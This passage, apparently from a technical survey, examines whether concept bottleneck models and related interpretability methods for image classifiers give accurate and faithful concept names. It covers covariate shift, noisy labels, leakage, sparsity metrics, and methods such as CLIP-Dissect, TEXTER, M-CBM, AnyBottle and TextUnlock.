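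Concept accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no answers about the concepts, can also mislead. VLG-CBM's is 85%, but each object has only one shape, one colour and one texture. Most concepts are therefore absent from any given image, and a layer that nearly always answers "no" will usually be right. The model in the second row shows the opposite case. Only 70% of its answers are correct, but an oracle head reaches 99%. Its concept directions were almost right, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to reference directions learned from the true labels, so probably only the cut-off between "yes" and "no" was wrong.

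The cosine similarity isn't a reliable test by itself, though. It was 0.02 both for the model trained on noisy labels, which got 98% of the concepts right, and for VLG-CBM.

### When the concept images look different

The post-hoc CBMs in the table fail because of *covariate shift*. The concept keeps its meaning, but the images used to learn it look different from those in the task. The layer trained on abstract patterns was 98% accurate on such patterns but 77% on the objects. The same could happen to a "stripes" direction learned from pictures of fabric and then applied to zebras.

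Schmalwasser and colleagues adapt a known bound from statistical learning theory to describe the damage:

error on the task ≤ error on the concept images + ½ D + S + λ.

D measures how much the encoder's activations differ between the two sets of images. To estimate it, the researchers train a simple classifier to tell from the activations which set an image belongs to. If its error rate is ε, then D is about 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 2 if it is always right. S accounts for the limited number of images, and λ is the lowest combined error that a single concept layer can achieve on the two sets.

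The team treats λ as negligible because the concept means the same thing in both sets. This assumption is generous because the concept layer is usually linear, and a shared meaning doesn't guarantee that one direction can identify the concept in both sets. The bound is also uninformative when the two sets are easy to tell apart, since D = 2 allows an error of 100%.

D was a much better warning sign. Its correlation with the loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9 across pairs of image sets from Elements, and above 0.85 in a similar test with CUB and Broden. Calculating D doesn't require concept labels for the task, so the owner of a post-hoc CBM could check it before trusting the concept names.

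### When the labels are consistently wrong

Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM avoid this shift by learning their concepts on the task's own images. But the labels come from another model, which makes mistakes. Schmalwasser and colleagues work out when such mistakes matter. Let δ be the label an image received minus its true label. For a linear concept layer with a standard training objective, training on the imperfect labels gives a layer that is also optimal for the true ones if

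average over images of δ × fⱼ = 0

for every activation fⱼ. This holds if all the labels are right, and also if the mistakes are unrelated to anything the encoder represents. It fails if a labelling model reports a boat whenever it sees water, for example, because the layer then learns to respond to water.

Random mistakes in the labels do little harm. Suppose 100 images have stripes, 100 don't, and a quarter of the labels in each group are flipped at random. Then 75 of the striped images and 25 of the plain ones are labelled "stripes", so the average label is 0.75 for striped images and 0.25 for plain ones. A layer fitted to these labels still gives striped images the higher score, and a cut-off of 0.5 separates the groups. These flips don't satisfy the condition above, because the average error is −0.25 in the striped group and +0.25 in the plain one, but they pull the scores towards the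 middle without changing their order. If the 25 false "stripes" labels all fell on pictures of fences, however, the layer would learn to give fences a high stripe score.

On Elements, the errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO were all clearly correlated with the encoder's activations, unlike errors from random flips. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest using this correlation to choose among labelling models. By that measure Grounding DINO is best, with the lowest average correlation (0.142), followed by CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155). The oracle head gives the opposite ranking. The differences in correlation are small, and the measure doesn't account for the size of the errors, which also matters according to the team's own analysis. Correlation therefore doesn't seem a safe basis for choosing a labelling model.

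The result for VLG-CBM may also be much worse than it would be on photographs. Grounding DINO was trained on natural images, while Elements contains geometric shapes on a white background. The detector often failed to find the concepts, which Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute to this difference. The same caution probably applies to CLIP and DINOv3.

They found correlated errors on CUB for all three models, so the problem isn't limited to synthetic pictures. But CUB's human labels are themselves noisy, and the team reports no oracle-head test on birds. The 4% result shows that a trained head can be perfect even when the names fail almost completely, but not that VLG-CBM's names fail this badly on ordinary photographs.

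### Accurate concepts can leak too

Leakage can occur even when every concept is predicted correctly. Suppose the "stripes" score is 3 for zebras, 2 for striped shirts and 0 for anything without stripes. With a cut-off at 1, the model always identifies stripes correctly. But zebras also score higher than striped shirts, and the head can use that difference to distinguish them.

On Elements, the post-hoc CBM trained on images from the task made no concept errors. Yet it scored 0.56 on an established leakage measure, where 0 means no leakage. This was the highest score of the four post-hoc versions, and the version trained on abstract patterns had the lowest, at 0.41. A low leakage score therefore doesn't imply accurate names, so leakage and name accuracy need separate tests.

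*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025; ICLR 2026) traces leakage to how CBMs are trained. The training objective rewards each score for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing other information. In the worst case, a single score could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective. If the listed concepts don't fully determine the class, extra information helps the model predict the class, so training encourages leakage.

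The researchers tested this by leaving known factors out of the concept list. In Shapes3D, a dataset of rendered scenes, the task was to recognise an object's shape, and the colours of the floor and wall were among the hidden factors. They trained one network to predict a hidden factor from the true concept labels, and another to predict it from those labels plus the CBM's scores. The difference between their predictions shows how much of the uncertainty about the hidden factor the scores remove. If the scores contained only the named concepts, they would remove 0%.

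The team also proposes a remedy, the Minimal CBM, which adds a penalty for scores that can't be predicted from their concept labels. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the score towards 3 if the concept is present and towards −3 if it is absent. The table shows the strictest version.

| Dataset | Hidden information: standard network | CBM | Minimal CBM | Class accuracy: CBM | Minimal CBM |
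|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (robot arm scenes) | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (rendered scenes) | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

Shapes3D gives the clearest result. All the models predicted every concept correctly, and the ordinary CBM also recognised every shape. When the scores could contain only the concepts, shape accuracy fell to 30%. Most of the CBM's success must therefore have come from information other than the named concepts. Its scores also reduced uncertainty about the scene's orientation by about 21%, although orientation was useless for the task.

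The effect is much smaller on photographs. The CBM for CUB retained as much hidden information as the standard network, but this was only 3.8%. On CIFAR-10, the penalty hardly reduced the leakage. The paper's title fairly describes the training objective, since nothing in the objective creates a bottleneck. How much information leaks seems to depend on how much the concept list leaves out, and in the two rendered datasets the list left out nearly everything that mattered for the class.

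Leakage also makes a model harder to correct, because overwriting a mistaken concept score also removes the extra information it carried. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting many concepts at once could increase an ordinary CBM's error, much as Koh and colleagues had seen in one of their knee models. Minimal CBMs benefited more from corrections, except on AwA2, where all the models leaked little and behaved almost identically.

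The remedy lowered accuracy on CUB by about four percentage points, and someone has to decide how strict the penalty should be without being able to measure information about unlabelled factors. It also ties each score to a label rather than to the meaning of a word. If CLIP wrongly labels fences as stripes, training will push a Minimal CBM more strongly to reproduce that mistake.

### Limits on how many concepts may contribute

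Limiting how many concepts the head may use also restricts leakage. VLG-CBM introduced the *number of effective concepts* (NEC), which is the number of non-zero weights in the head, averaged over the classes. The paper showed that a random concept layer can match the original classifier if the head uses all its weights and there are about as many concepts as activations. As NEC falls, the random layer does worse, because a head that can use only five random mixtures of several hundred activations misses most of the information in them. In the toy example, the head needs all three false concepts to get the right score, and without "wheel" the zebra score would be 12.5.

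De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that NEC is too restrictive when there are few classes. With three classes and an NEC of 5, the whole model can use at most 15 concepts. But pictures of the same class, such as a peeled pineapple and one growing in a field, can look so different that they need different concepts.

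Their alternative, the *number of contributing concepts* (NCC), counts concepts separately for each image. For one image and one class, take the size of each concept's contribution, ignoring its sign, and sort the contributions from largest to smallest. The count is the smallest k for which

sum of the k largest contributions ≥ τ × sum of all contributions.

NCC is the average of this count over all images and classes, usually with τ = 0.95. For "fur", "wheel" and "beak", the sizes are 10.5, 2.5 and 2, which add up to 15. The first two cover 87% of the total, which is less than 95%, so the count is 3. If τ is 1, NCC equals NEC, provided no concept score is exactly zero.

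Both measures make explanations short and allow a fairer comparison between models with different numbers of concepts, but neither measures whether a concept matches its name. Suppose a concept called "savannah" has the direction (2, 1, 0), the same as the zebra weights. A head that uses only this concept, with a weight of 1, gives every image its correct zebra score. Its NEC and NCC for the class are both 1, the best possible values, even though the "savannah" concept actually detects zebras.

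De Santis and colleagues found that this happens in VLG-CBM. They replaced its concepts for the CUB birds with random phrases such as "bird pizza" and otherwise ran the original code. The model came close to the original classifier's accuracy with an NCC of only about 1.5. Because the detector checks each image only for its own class's concepts, a phrase assigned to a single species can get a positive label only on images of that species, so learning the phrase is nearly the same as learning the species.

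When the researchers had the detector check every image for every concept, accuracy fell substantially for both random and real concepts. Real concepts then did slightly better than random ones at low NCC. The researchers estimate that checking ImageNet this way would take about 300 days on a single graphics processor.

Even with this change, a low NCC is weak evidence that the concept scores are accurate. At an NCC of 5, the corrected VLG-CBM classified 69.1% of the birds correctly. But when the team compared its concept scores on new images with the detector's own labels, the scores reached only 62% on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that limiting NCC doesn't eliminate leakage, because models with random words remain far more accurate than chance. Their own model, which takes its concepts from the original classifier, was clearly more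 accurate with real concepts than with random words at an NCC of 3 to 5, but about equally accurate with either at 10 or more.

### Deleting a concept by name

If the names were accurate and complete, a user could stop a model from relying on something by deleting the concept named after it. Enouen and Galhotra (2025) tested this with six people in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*. One task was Waterbirds, where a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds but can use the background as a shortcut, because most waterbirds in the training images appear in front of water. The key measure is accuracy on the group of images the model classifies worst, such as waterbirds on land.

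When the participants removed the concepts they considered irrelevant from a post-hoc CBM, accuracy on the worst group fell from 25.8% to 13.9%. Retraining the head without those concepts raised it to 33.2%, but background concepts such as "water" and "bamboo" now appeared among the most important ones. Also giving more weight to training images that broke the usual link between bird and background raised accuracy to 55.6%, the best result, although results varied a lot between runs.

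Deleting a concept had improved accuracy in the post-hoc CBM tests described earlier, where the concept was removed only for the misled class. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that their own model, which had only about 10 to 30 concepts, relied so heavily on the background that little else was left after deletion.

They also warn that the remaining concepts may partly encode the deleted ones. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because "water" and "bamboo" are accurate names for backgrounds, and a user who noticed them could delete them too. If "duck-like body" also responded to water, a user could not tell from the list of names that it should be removed.

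## Can learned concepts be named afterwards?

Most bottleneck models start with a list of names and train a layer to match them. Other methods first identify the features a trained classifier already responds to, then look for words to describe them. Some researchers use those words to explain the frozen classifier, while others build a new predictor from the named concepts.

### Describing single units

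A *unit* is any part of a network that outputs one number for an image or region, such as a single activation or a concept from a sparse autoencoder. In 2017, Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, an early method for naming units. It uses images in which people have marked the pixels that show each concept, and names a unit after the concept whose pixels overlap most with the regions where the unit is strongly active. MILAN, by Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), instead describes each unit with a short phrase, chosen to fit the unit's most active regions but be unusual for other regions.

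Oikarinen and Weng's CLIP-Dissect (2023) names a unit without using marked pixels or human descriptions. It records the unit's activation on a collection of images, uses CLIP to score the same images against every phrase on a list, and picks the phrase whose scores follow the activations most closely. The numbers below are invented to show the matching step.

| Image | Unit's activation | CLIP: "stripes" | CLIP: "zebra" | CLIP: "animal" |
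|---|---|---|---|---|
| zebra | 5 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| striped shirt | 4 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| horse | 1 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| empty field | 0 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| correlation with the unit | | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.13 |

"Stripes" is a better name than "zebra" because its scores rise and fall with the unit's activation, even though "zebra" has the highest single score in the table. Correlation is the simplest measure of this match. Oikarinen and Weng preferred a measure that also penalises phrases that fit almost any image. Either way, the method can only return a phrase from the list.

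All three methods provide names and leave the classifier unchanged. Each assumes that its source of names (the pixel labels, the phrase writer or CLIP) covers the concept. None of them measures how much a unit contributes to a class score, so they don't address faithfulness.

### A well-described unit may not matter

Suppose the toy classifier's third activation responds only to sky. "Sky" would then be a perfect name for it. The activation adds to the horse score, whose weights are (0, 2, 1), but it never changes the zebra score, whose weights are (2, 1, 0). The name is equally accurate for both classes, so we can't use it to work out which score depends on the sky.

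*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) makes this limit explicit. It treats a description as an approximation of how an image produces a unit's activation, and leaves aside explanations of how the unit affects the output. Most existing descriptions are of the first kind.

A description can also mislead about the image being explained, because people and programs usually write it from the images where the unit is most active. If a unit responds strongly to stripes and weakly to fences, its top images may show only stripes. If this unit has a weight of 2 for zebra, a photograph of a fence that activates it at a level of 2 adds 4 points to the zebra score, and the explanation will wrongly attribute those points to stripes.

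### Would a bad description get a low score?

Researchers have used many measures to judge descriptions of units. The most common check is probably to show people the images that activate a unit most and ask whether the description fits. To illustrate the problem, Oikarinen and colleagues use a unit that is active only on pets and a test set of six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

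| Description | Share of active images that fit the description | Share of fitting images that activate the unit | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The common check corresponds to the first column of numbers, where "animal" scores as well as "pet". The next column has the opposite weakness, since "dog" and "cat" get perfect scores there despite being too narrow. *Intersection over union* is the number of images where the unit is active and the description fits, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. Only "pet" gets a perfect score on this measure.

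The team turned this idea into two sanity checks. The missing-labels test starts with the correct labels for a concept and deletes a random half of the positive ones, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds false positive labels, which imitates one that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Of 18 measures, only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1-score, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

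The mean activation difference, which failed, can barely change when many labels are wrong. It is a unit's average activation on images with the concept minus its average on images without it. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 images show pets, and the unit outputs 1 for those and 0 for the rest. With correct labels, the difference is 1. If we delete half of the pet labels, the five images still labelled as pets average 1, and the other 995, which include the five unlabelled pets, average only 0.005. The difference falls only to 0.995, while intersection over union falls from 1 to 0.5.

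Oikarinen and colleagues consider passing the checks necessary but not sufficient for a good measure, which also needs reliable concept labels. They recommend testing a description on different images from those used to write it. The checks show which measures can detect a bad description, but not how often CLIP-Dissect or any other method produces one.

### TEXTER: describing what drove the prediction

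*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025; Findings of CVPR 2026) introduces TEXTER, a method meant to describe only the units that contributed to a prediction. TEXTER builds on Text-To-Concept, which maps a classifier's activations for a whole image into CLIP's space and returns the closest phrases. Text-To-Concept tends to describe whatever dominates the picture. For one image that a classifier had labelled "person", it returned "sedan shape", "dashboard" and "steering wheel".

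TEXTER first calculates each unit's contribution to the class score with *integrated gradients*. This method raises the activations gradually from zero to their real values and adds up how sensitive the score is to each one along the way. If the head is a weighted sum, each contribution is the weight times the activation. For the zebra photograph, the three activations contribute 6, 4 and 0 points, so the third would be chosen last, however good its description.

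TEXTER picks the six units with the highest contributions and generates an artificial *concept image* that activates them as strongly as possible. It adjusts this image over 512 steps and restricts its frequency content to keep it close to natural images. The classifier's encoder then processes the concept image, and a pretrained linear map converts the activations to CLIP's format.

The last step compares the result with about 130 phrases and returns the three closest. A language model supplies 100 of the phrases from the class name alone, and a model that also takes the photograph as input supplies the other 30. For the "person" image, TEXTER returned "hairstyle", "hair" and "facial expression".

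Yamauchi and colleagues first checked whether classifiers assign a concept image to the same class as the original photograph. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and generated the concept images both from the encoder's activations and from the concepts of a sparse autoencoder.

| Classifier | Same class, encoder's activations | Same class, sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
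| DINO ResNet-50 | 79% | 48% |
| ViT | 11% | 99% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 8% | 89% |

The last two classifiers are *transformers*, a newer type of network, and for them the autoencoder is essential. The high percentages show that the selected units together can produce the class, but not that the artificial image preserves everything that mattered in the photograph. With the autoencoder, the ViT's scores for the photograph and the concept image, taken across all classes, had an average cosine similarity of only 0.44, so even that classifier reacted quite differently to the two.

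The tests of the phrases themselves are less convincing. Yamauchi and colleagues used CLIP to score how well each method's phrases matched TEXTER's concept images, using images from PASCAL VOC, a dataset of photographs that often show several objects. For ResNet-50, TEXTER scored 0.227, Text-To-Concept 0.207 and randomly chosen phrases 0.205. But TEXTER had an advantage, because it had selected its phrases to match those images. When they compared the phrases with the original photographs from ImageNet instead, Text-To-Concept did better for all five classifiers. They expected this, since Text-To-Concept is meant to describe the whole picture, but it means that neither comparison provides a neutral reference for judging the phrases.

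A third test comes closer to measuring faithfulness. A segmentation model finds the region each phrase refers to, and the team inserts or deletes that region and records how the class score changes. TEXTER had the best results for all five classifiers, sometimes by a small margin. On ResNet-50, it scored 0.490 on insertion, compared with 0.482 for random phrases, and 0.280 on deletion (where lower is better), compared with 0.300. On ResNet-18, the insertion scores were 0.508 for TEXTER and 0.469 for random phrases.

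This test has the same weakness as a heatmap. As Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge, "cat body" and "striped pattern" can refer to nearly the same region, and deleting that region doesn't show which one the classifier used. They also point out that a phrase can be plausible without describing the evidence the classifier used for its prediction.

The way TEXTER gets its phrases makes this a real risk. When a classifier wrongly labelled a water snake as a stick insect, TEXTER returned phrases such as "slender antennae" and "slender body segments". The team suggests that the classifier mistook background twigs for parts of an insect. That could be right, but a language model asked to describe stick insects would produce similar phrases without any information from the classifier.

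TEXTER leaves the classifier unchanged and, unlike CLIP-Dissect, chooses units by their effect on the score. But it depends on the assumption that the concept image and the translation into CLIP's space preserve the reasons for the prediction. The phrases don't have contributions that add up to a class score. The names are also only assumed to be accurate, because the tests don't compare them with independent concept labels.

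### M-CBM: training a new concept to fit the name

De Santis and colleagues take the opposite approach to an uncertain name by using it to train a new concept detector. Their method, M-CBM, was published in March 2026 and has four steps.

1. **Finding concepts.** A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary from the trained classifier's activations. The team removes concepts that are rarely active and have almost no effect on the predictions.
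2. **Naming them.** GPT-4.1, a language model that can also read images, receives 10 images that strongly activate a concept and 10 that don't activate it. The active images have the relevant regions highlighted. Half of the inactive ones are random and half look similar to the active ones, so the name has to capture a fine difference. GPT-4.1 may not use class names, and the team merges names that mean practically the same thing.
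3. **Annotating images.** GPT-4.1 then decides whether the named concept is present in each of about 1,000 images, half of them active and half inactive. It sees 25 images at a time in a grid, along with the 25 images that activate the original concept most.
4. **Building the new model.** The encoder stays frozen. A new concept layer learns to predict GPT-4.1's answers, and a new sparse head learns the true class labels from the concept scores.

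The finished models have 278 concepts for the CUB birds, 73 for the ISIC2018 skin lesions and 2,648 for ImageNet. Naming and annotation cost about 16 cents per concept.

After the second step, the autoencoder's concepts have names and could be used as they are. De Santis and colleagues instead train a new unit to fit each name, because they regard a name as "only a hypothesis" about what the original unit does, and such hypotheses are hard to test.

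Retraining a concept can make its name more accurate while moving the concept away from what the classifier computed. Suppose a unit in the autoencoder responds to any strong contrast between black and white. The ten images that activate it most strongly show zebras and pedestrian crossings, so GPT-4.1 names it "stripes". During annotation, GPT-4.1 labels a penguin as having no stripes, so the retrained concept learns not to respond to penguins. The name now fits better, but the original classifier still reacts to the penguin's black and white, and the new explanation no longer shows this.

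#### How accurate are the new names?

On new images, M-CBM's concept scores agreed well with GPT-4.1's answers, reaching 90% for the birds and 89% for ImageNet, where guessing would give 50%. The corrected VLG-CBM reached 62% for the birds. However, the two models had different concepts and different labellers. M-CBM's test images were also mostly ones where the original concept was either strongly active or inactive, which may have made the test easier.

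GPT-4.1's answers are doubtful. They matched human labels for 293 bird attributes 69.5% of the time, and 65.9% without the reference images. Showing GPT-4.1 one image at a time raised agreement to 74.0%, but would have increased the annotation cost for ImageNet from $370 to $9,250. The human labels are noisy, so the true accuracy could be higher. Still, a concept layer that reproduces GPT-4.1's answers well could repeat many of its mistakes.

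The reference images could also cause errors if some don't show the intended concept. To test this, the team replaced 5 of the 25 with images of a different attribute. GPT-4.1 then wrongly detected the intended concept in 23.2% of the images that showed only the other attribute, compared with 19.8% of ordinary images without the concept. The difference wasn't statistically significant, which suggests a few bad references do little harm. But even without them, the false-positive rate of 19.8% is high, at least when judged by the human labels.

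#### Accuracy compared with the original

De Santis and colleagues compared M-CBM with earlier models under the condition that about five concepts accounted for 95% of the contributions to a class score. One of those models, DN-CBM (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024), uses a sparse autoencoder's concepts directly as the bottleneck and names each one after the word closest to its direction in CLIP's space. DN-CBM requires a CLIP encoder, so the table shows its result with the better of two CLIP encoders.

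| Model | CUB birds | ISIC2018 skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Corrected VLG-CBM | 69.1% | 64.6% | too costly to run |
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| DN-CBM | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |

M-CBM scores 3 to 7 percentage points below the original but clearly above the other bottleneck models. Its lead over them shrinks when explanations are allowed to be longer. Averaged over budgets from 5 to 30 concepts, M-CBM reached 74.2% on the birds and Label-free CBM 71.1%. The comparison with DN-CBM is also less direct, because the two use different encoders.

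The results depend heavily on the model that names and annotates the concepts. M-CBM's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 72.2% to 56.8% when InternVL3.5, an open-source model, replaced GPT-4.1 and an open-source tool was also used to merge the names. InternVL3.5 gave more generic names, so more of them merged and only 1,768 concepts remained. The two sets of explanations could therefore give readers different impressions of what the original classifier had learned, even though it was the same in both cases.

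M-CBM names its concepts and trains them to match the names, but it keeps only the encoder of the original classifier and replaces the head. Its explanations are faithful to the new model if the user sees every contribution. They are assumed to describe the original too, because of where the concepts came from, but the new head is trained on the true labels, not on the original's scores. Schmalwasser and colleagues showed with random concepts that high accuracy doesn't show that the names are right, although a small concept budget limits this kind of leakage.

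PCBM-ReD, the method in *Concepts from Representations*, also uses a multimodal language model to name concepts from a sparse autoencoder. But it then rewrites CLIP's image activations as a combination of the text activations of a few names, and trains a new head on the result. Like DN-CBM, it keeps the encoder but replaces any existing head, and it assumes that closeness in CLIP's space makes a name accurate.

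### AnyBottle: choosing concepts by disagreement

M-CBM takes its concepts from the original classifier but never checks whether the new model agrees with that classifier. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, October 2026) uses disagreement between the original model, called the *teacher*, and the new model to decide which concepts to include. In the image experiments, the teacher is a small network that the researchers trained on a frozen encoder's activations, so it stands in for a classifier already in use.

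AnyBottle starts with a large dictionary from a sparse autoencoder. An optional step fine-tunes the autoencoder to preserve the teacher's probabilities, with a KL term like the one in FACE. The method then adds concepts one at a time. In each round, it finds the weighted sum of the concepts selected so far that comes closest to the teacher's outputs on all the images. The part this sum can't reproduce is the *residual*, R. For a single class, a candidate concept with activations c gets the score

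|c · R| / |c|,

and the candidate with the highest score joins the bottleneck.

We can illustrate this with the three images from the earlier NMF example. In the first round, the method has no concepts yet, so the residual is the difference between each image's zebra score and the average score of 6.67.

| Image | Teacher's zebra score | Residual | Stripes | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.33 | 3 | 1 |
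| 2 | 6 | −0.67 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | −2.67 | 1 | 1 |
| selection score | | | 1.60 | 0.47 |

The first round selects stripes. The best predictions from stripes and a constant are 9.67, 6.67 and 3.67, which leave residuals of 0.33, −0.67 and 0.33. Adding grass in the second round reproduces all three scores exactly.

Comparing thousands of concepts in every round would be slow, so after the first round AnyBottle takes the images with the largest residuals and finds regions that influence the teacher but not the current bottleneck. Only concepts active in these regions can become candidates. On Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, round 11 added a concept for toothed chains, which helped with chainsaws, and round 15 added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls.

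Across six image datasets, AnyBottle used 145 concepts on average, and its accuracy was 0.4 percentage points below the teacher's. Random selection required 231 concepts, and its accuracy was 2.1 points below the teacher's. AnyBottle's concepts were also more consistent, scoring 0.36 compared with 0.27 on the measure used for FaCT. The selection procedure therefore helps, but even random selection from the dictionary came close to the teacher's accuracy.

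The final training step weakens AnyBottle's connection to its teacher. After the selection, a new head learns from the true labels instead of the teacher's outputs, so it can learn to correct the teacher's mistakes. On a dataset of flowers, AnyBottle was more accurate than its teacher, so the two must have disagreed on at least some of the images. Training also hides the later concepts at random so that the head can make a prediction from just the first few. This lets AnyBottle use two concepts for an easy picture of a gorilla and 14 for a difficult one of a polar bear.

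Stammer and colleagues say they aim for faithfulness rather than correctness. If the teacher relies on a misleading shortcut, they expect AnyBottle to select a concept for it, which a person could then notice. This is a reasonable expectation for the selection, but the main results don't show how closely the finished bottleneck follows the teacher, because they compare the two models' accuracy rather than how often they predict the same class.

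AnyBottle names its concepts last, using MAIA, an automated agent that proposes a name and then tests it by generating or editing images, for instance to find out whether a concept responds to colour or shape. This is more demanding than matching a unit's activations to CLIP scores, but it is practical because only the selected concepts need names. Stammer and colleagues still want a person to check the names, and they leave this to future work. AnyBottle therefore assumes that its names are accurate. It uses faithfulness to the teacher to select concepts but not to train the final head, and it replaces the teacher's predictions with its own.

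### TextUnlock: matching the original probabilities

In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025; Findings of CVPR 2026), Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis train their method, TextUnlock, on the original classifier's outputs, without using CLIP. They argue that explanations based on CLIP reflect how CLIP measures similarity and can import its biases.

TextUnlock uses a text encoder that turns phrases into lists of 384 numbers and has never processed an image. A small network learns to convert the frozen classifier's activations for a photograph into a list f of the same length. The text encoder turns the phrase "an image of a zebra" into a list u, and the cosine similarity of f and u becomes the new zebra score. If o stands for the original classifier's probabilities and p for the new ones, training minimises

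−Σₖ oₖ log pₖ,

summed over the classes k. Up to a constant, this is the KL divergence between the two. No true labels are involved, so training pushes the new scores to copy the original's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

Applying TextUnlock to 40 ImageNet classifiers lowered their accuracy by an average of about 0.2 percentage points. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.13% to 75.80%. The training objective gives reason to expect that individual predictions also stay close to those of the original classifier.

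Named concepts enter in a second stage. The text encoder converts 20,000 common English words into lists c, after the team has removed class names, their synonyms and broader terms such as "fish". The class score becomes

Σⱼ (f · cⱼ)(cⱼ · uₖ),

with all lists scaled to length 1. The first factor is the activation of word j in the image, and the second is its weight for class k. Neither requires further training. On ImageNet, the resulting bottleneck model was 73.9% accurate with the ResNet-50 and 86.4% with the best classifier, whose original accuracy was 87.5%.

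This second stage changes the scores again. Sammani and colleagues show that it would reproduce the TextUnlock scores if multiplying the word lists' table by its own transpose gave the identity matrix. The table for 20,000 ordinary words doesn't meet this condition, so the training that matched the probabilities guarantees nothing about the bottleneck that supplies the explanation.

#### Where does the word "stripes" get its score?

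TextUnlock is trained only on class names and the classifier's probabilities, without labels showing which photographs contain stripes. The word "stripes" gets a high score for zebra photographs because the text encoder places it near "an image of a zebra".

A version with two numbers instead of 384 shows the consequence. Suppose the list for zebra is (1, 0), the list for horse is (0, 1), and the list for "stripes" is (0.96, 0.28). For any photograph, the activation of "stripes" is then

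0.96 × zebra score + 0.28 × horse score.

A photograph with a zebra score of 0.8 and a horse score of 0.6 gets 0.94 for stripes whether or not stripes are visible. If the classifier mistook an empty savannah for a zebra, that picture would also get a high score for stripes.

The same algebra holds in the full model if the class lists span the text encoder's space, which is likely with 1,000 classes and 384 dimensions. Every word's activation is then a fixed weighted sum of the class scores TextUnlock has already calculated. The words can describe which classes an image resembles, but they aren't independent evidence of what the classifier detected in it.

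Some of the errors that Sammani and colleagues report fit this account. For the drake, a bird, the top words included "Rihanna" and "lyric", because the text encoder associates the name with the musician. For the African grey, a parrot, they included "Ethiopian" and "purple". The team replies that such words account for only about 0.01% of the total score and that a more specialised word list causes fewer mistakes. But if top-ranked words contribute so little, showing a user the top few explains almost nothing about the score.

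The team also removed concepts to see whether the bottleneck depended on them. For ten ImageNet classes, a language model listed five relevant concepts per class. Setting each image's relevant concepts to zero lowered accuracy with the ResNet-50 from 96.8% to 76.0%. This shows that the bottleneck uses these concepts, but their weights come from the text encoder, so the drop doesn't show that the original ResNet-50 relied on them.

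TextUnlock leaves the original encoder and head frozen, and its first stage trains directly to match the original probabilities. But the named explanation describes the new bottleneck, and the method assumes that the words are accurate and reflect the classifier's reasons. This is hard to judge from the output. For a picture of a dumbbell, for example, the strongest concept was "lift arm on the side". Sammani and colleagues interpret this as a known bias, since many training photographs of dumbbells include an arm, but the text encoder could have made the same association from language alone. Testing the original classifier on dumbbells with and without an arm would help distinguish the two explanations.

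## Can one method be named, faithful and leave the classifier unchanged?

M-CBM, AnyBottle and TextUnlock all explain a new predictor. TEXTER explains the original classifier, but it doesn't give its phrases contributions that add up to a score. Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), which Akash and colleagues published in July 2026, is supposed to avoid both problems by explaining a frozen classifier with concepts named from the start.

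ICE and CRAFT fit both tables in A ≈ U Wᵀ, which leaves their concepts without names. LAD instead fills in the concept activations first, using CLIP's scores for a list of phrases, and fits only the directions. Akash and colleagues call the fixed table S:

A ≈ S Wᵀ.

Column 7 of S contains CLIP's scores for phrase 7, so the seventh direction in W gets that phrase as its name.

### From a class name to 25 maps

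The phrases come from GPT-4o mini, a small language model. Given a class name, it must return exactly 25 phrases of two or three words, each describing a visible feature such as a part, texture, surrounding or action, without using the class name or obvious synonyms. LAD removes duplicates and vague words such as "object", then uses CLIP to rank the remaining phrases by how well they match the average of up to 100 images of the class. It also drops phrases that CLIP's text encoder treats as nearly identical to a higher-ranked one. If fewer than 25 are left, the language model tries again. After ten rounds, LAD stops applying the CLIP filter so that every class gets its full list. The phrases for "electric guitar" include "maple neck", "metal strings" and "stage lighting".

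LAD then maps where each phrase applies in each image, using the red-circle technique from *Show and Tell*, usually on a 7 × 7 grid. Each phrase's map becomes a column of S.

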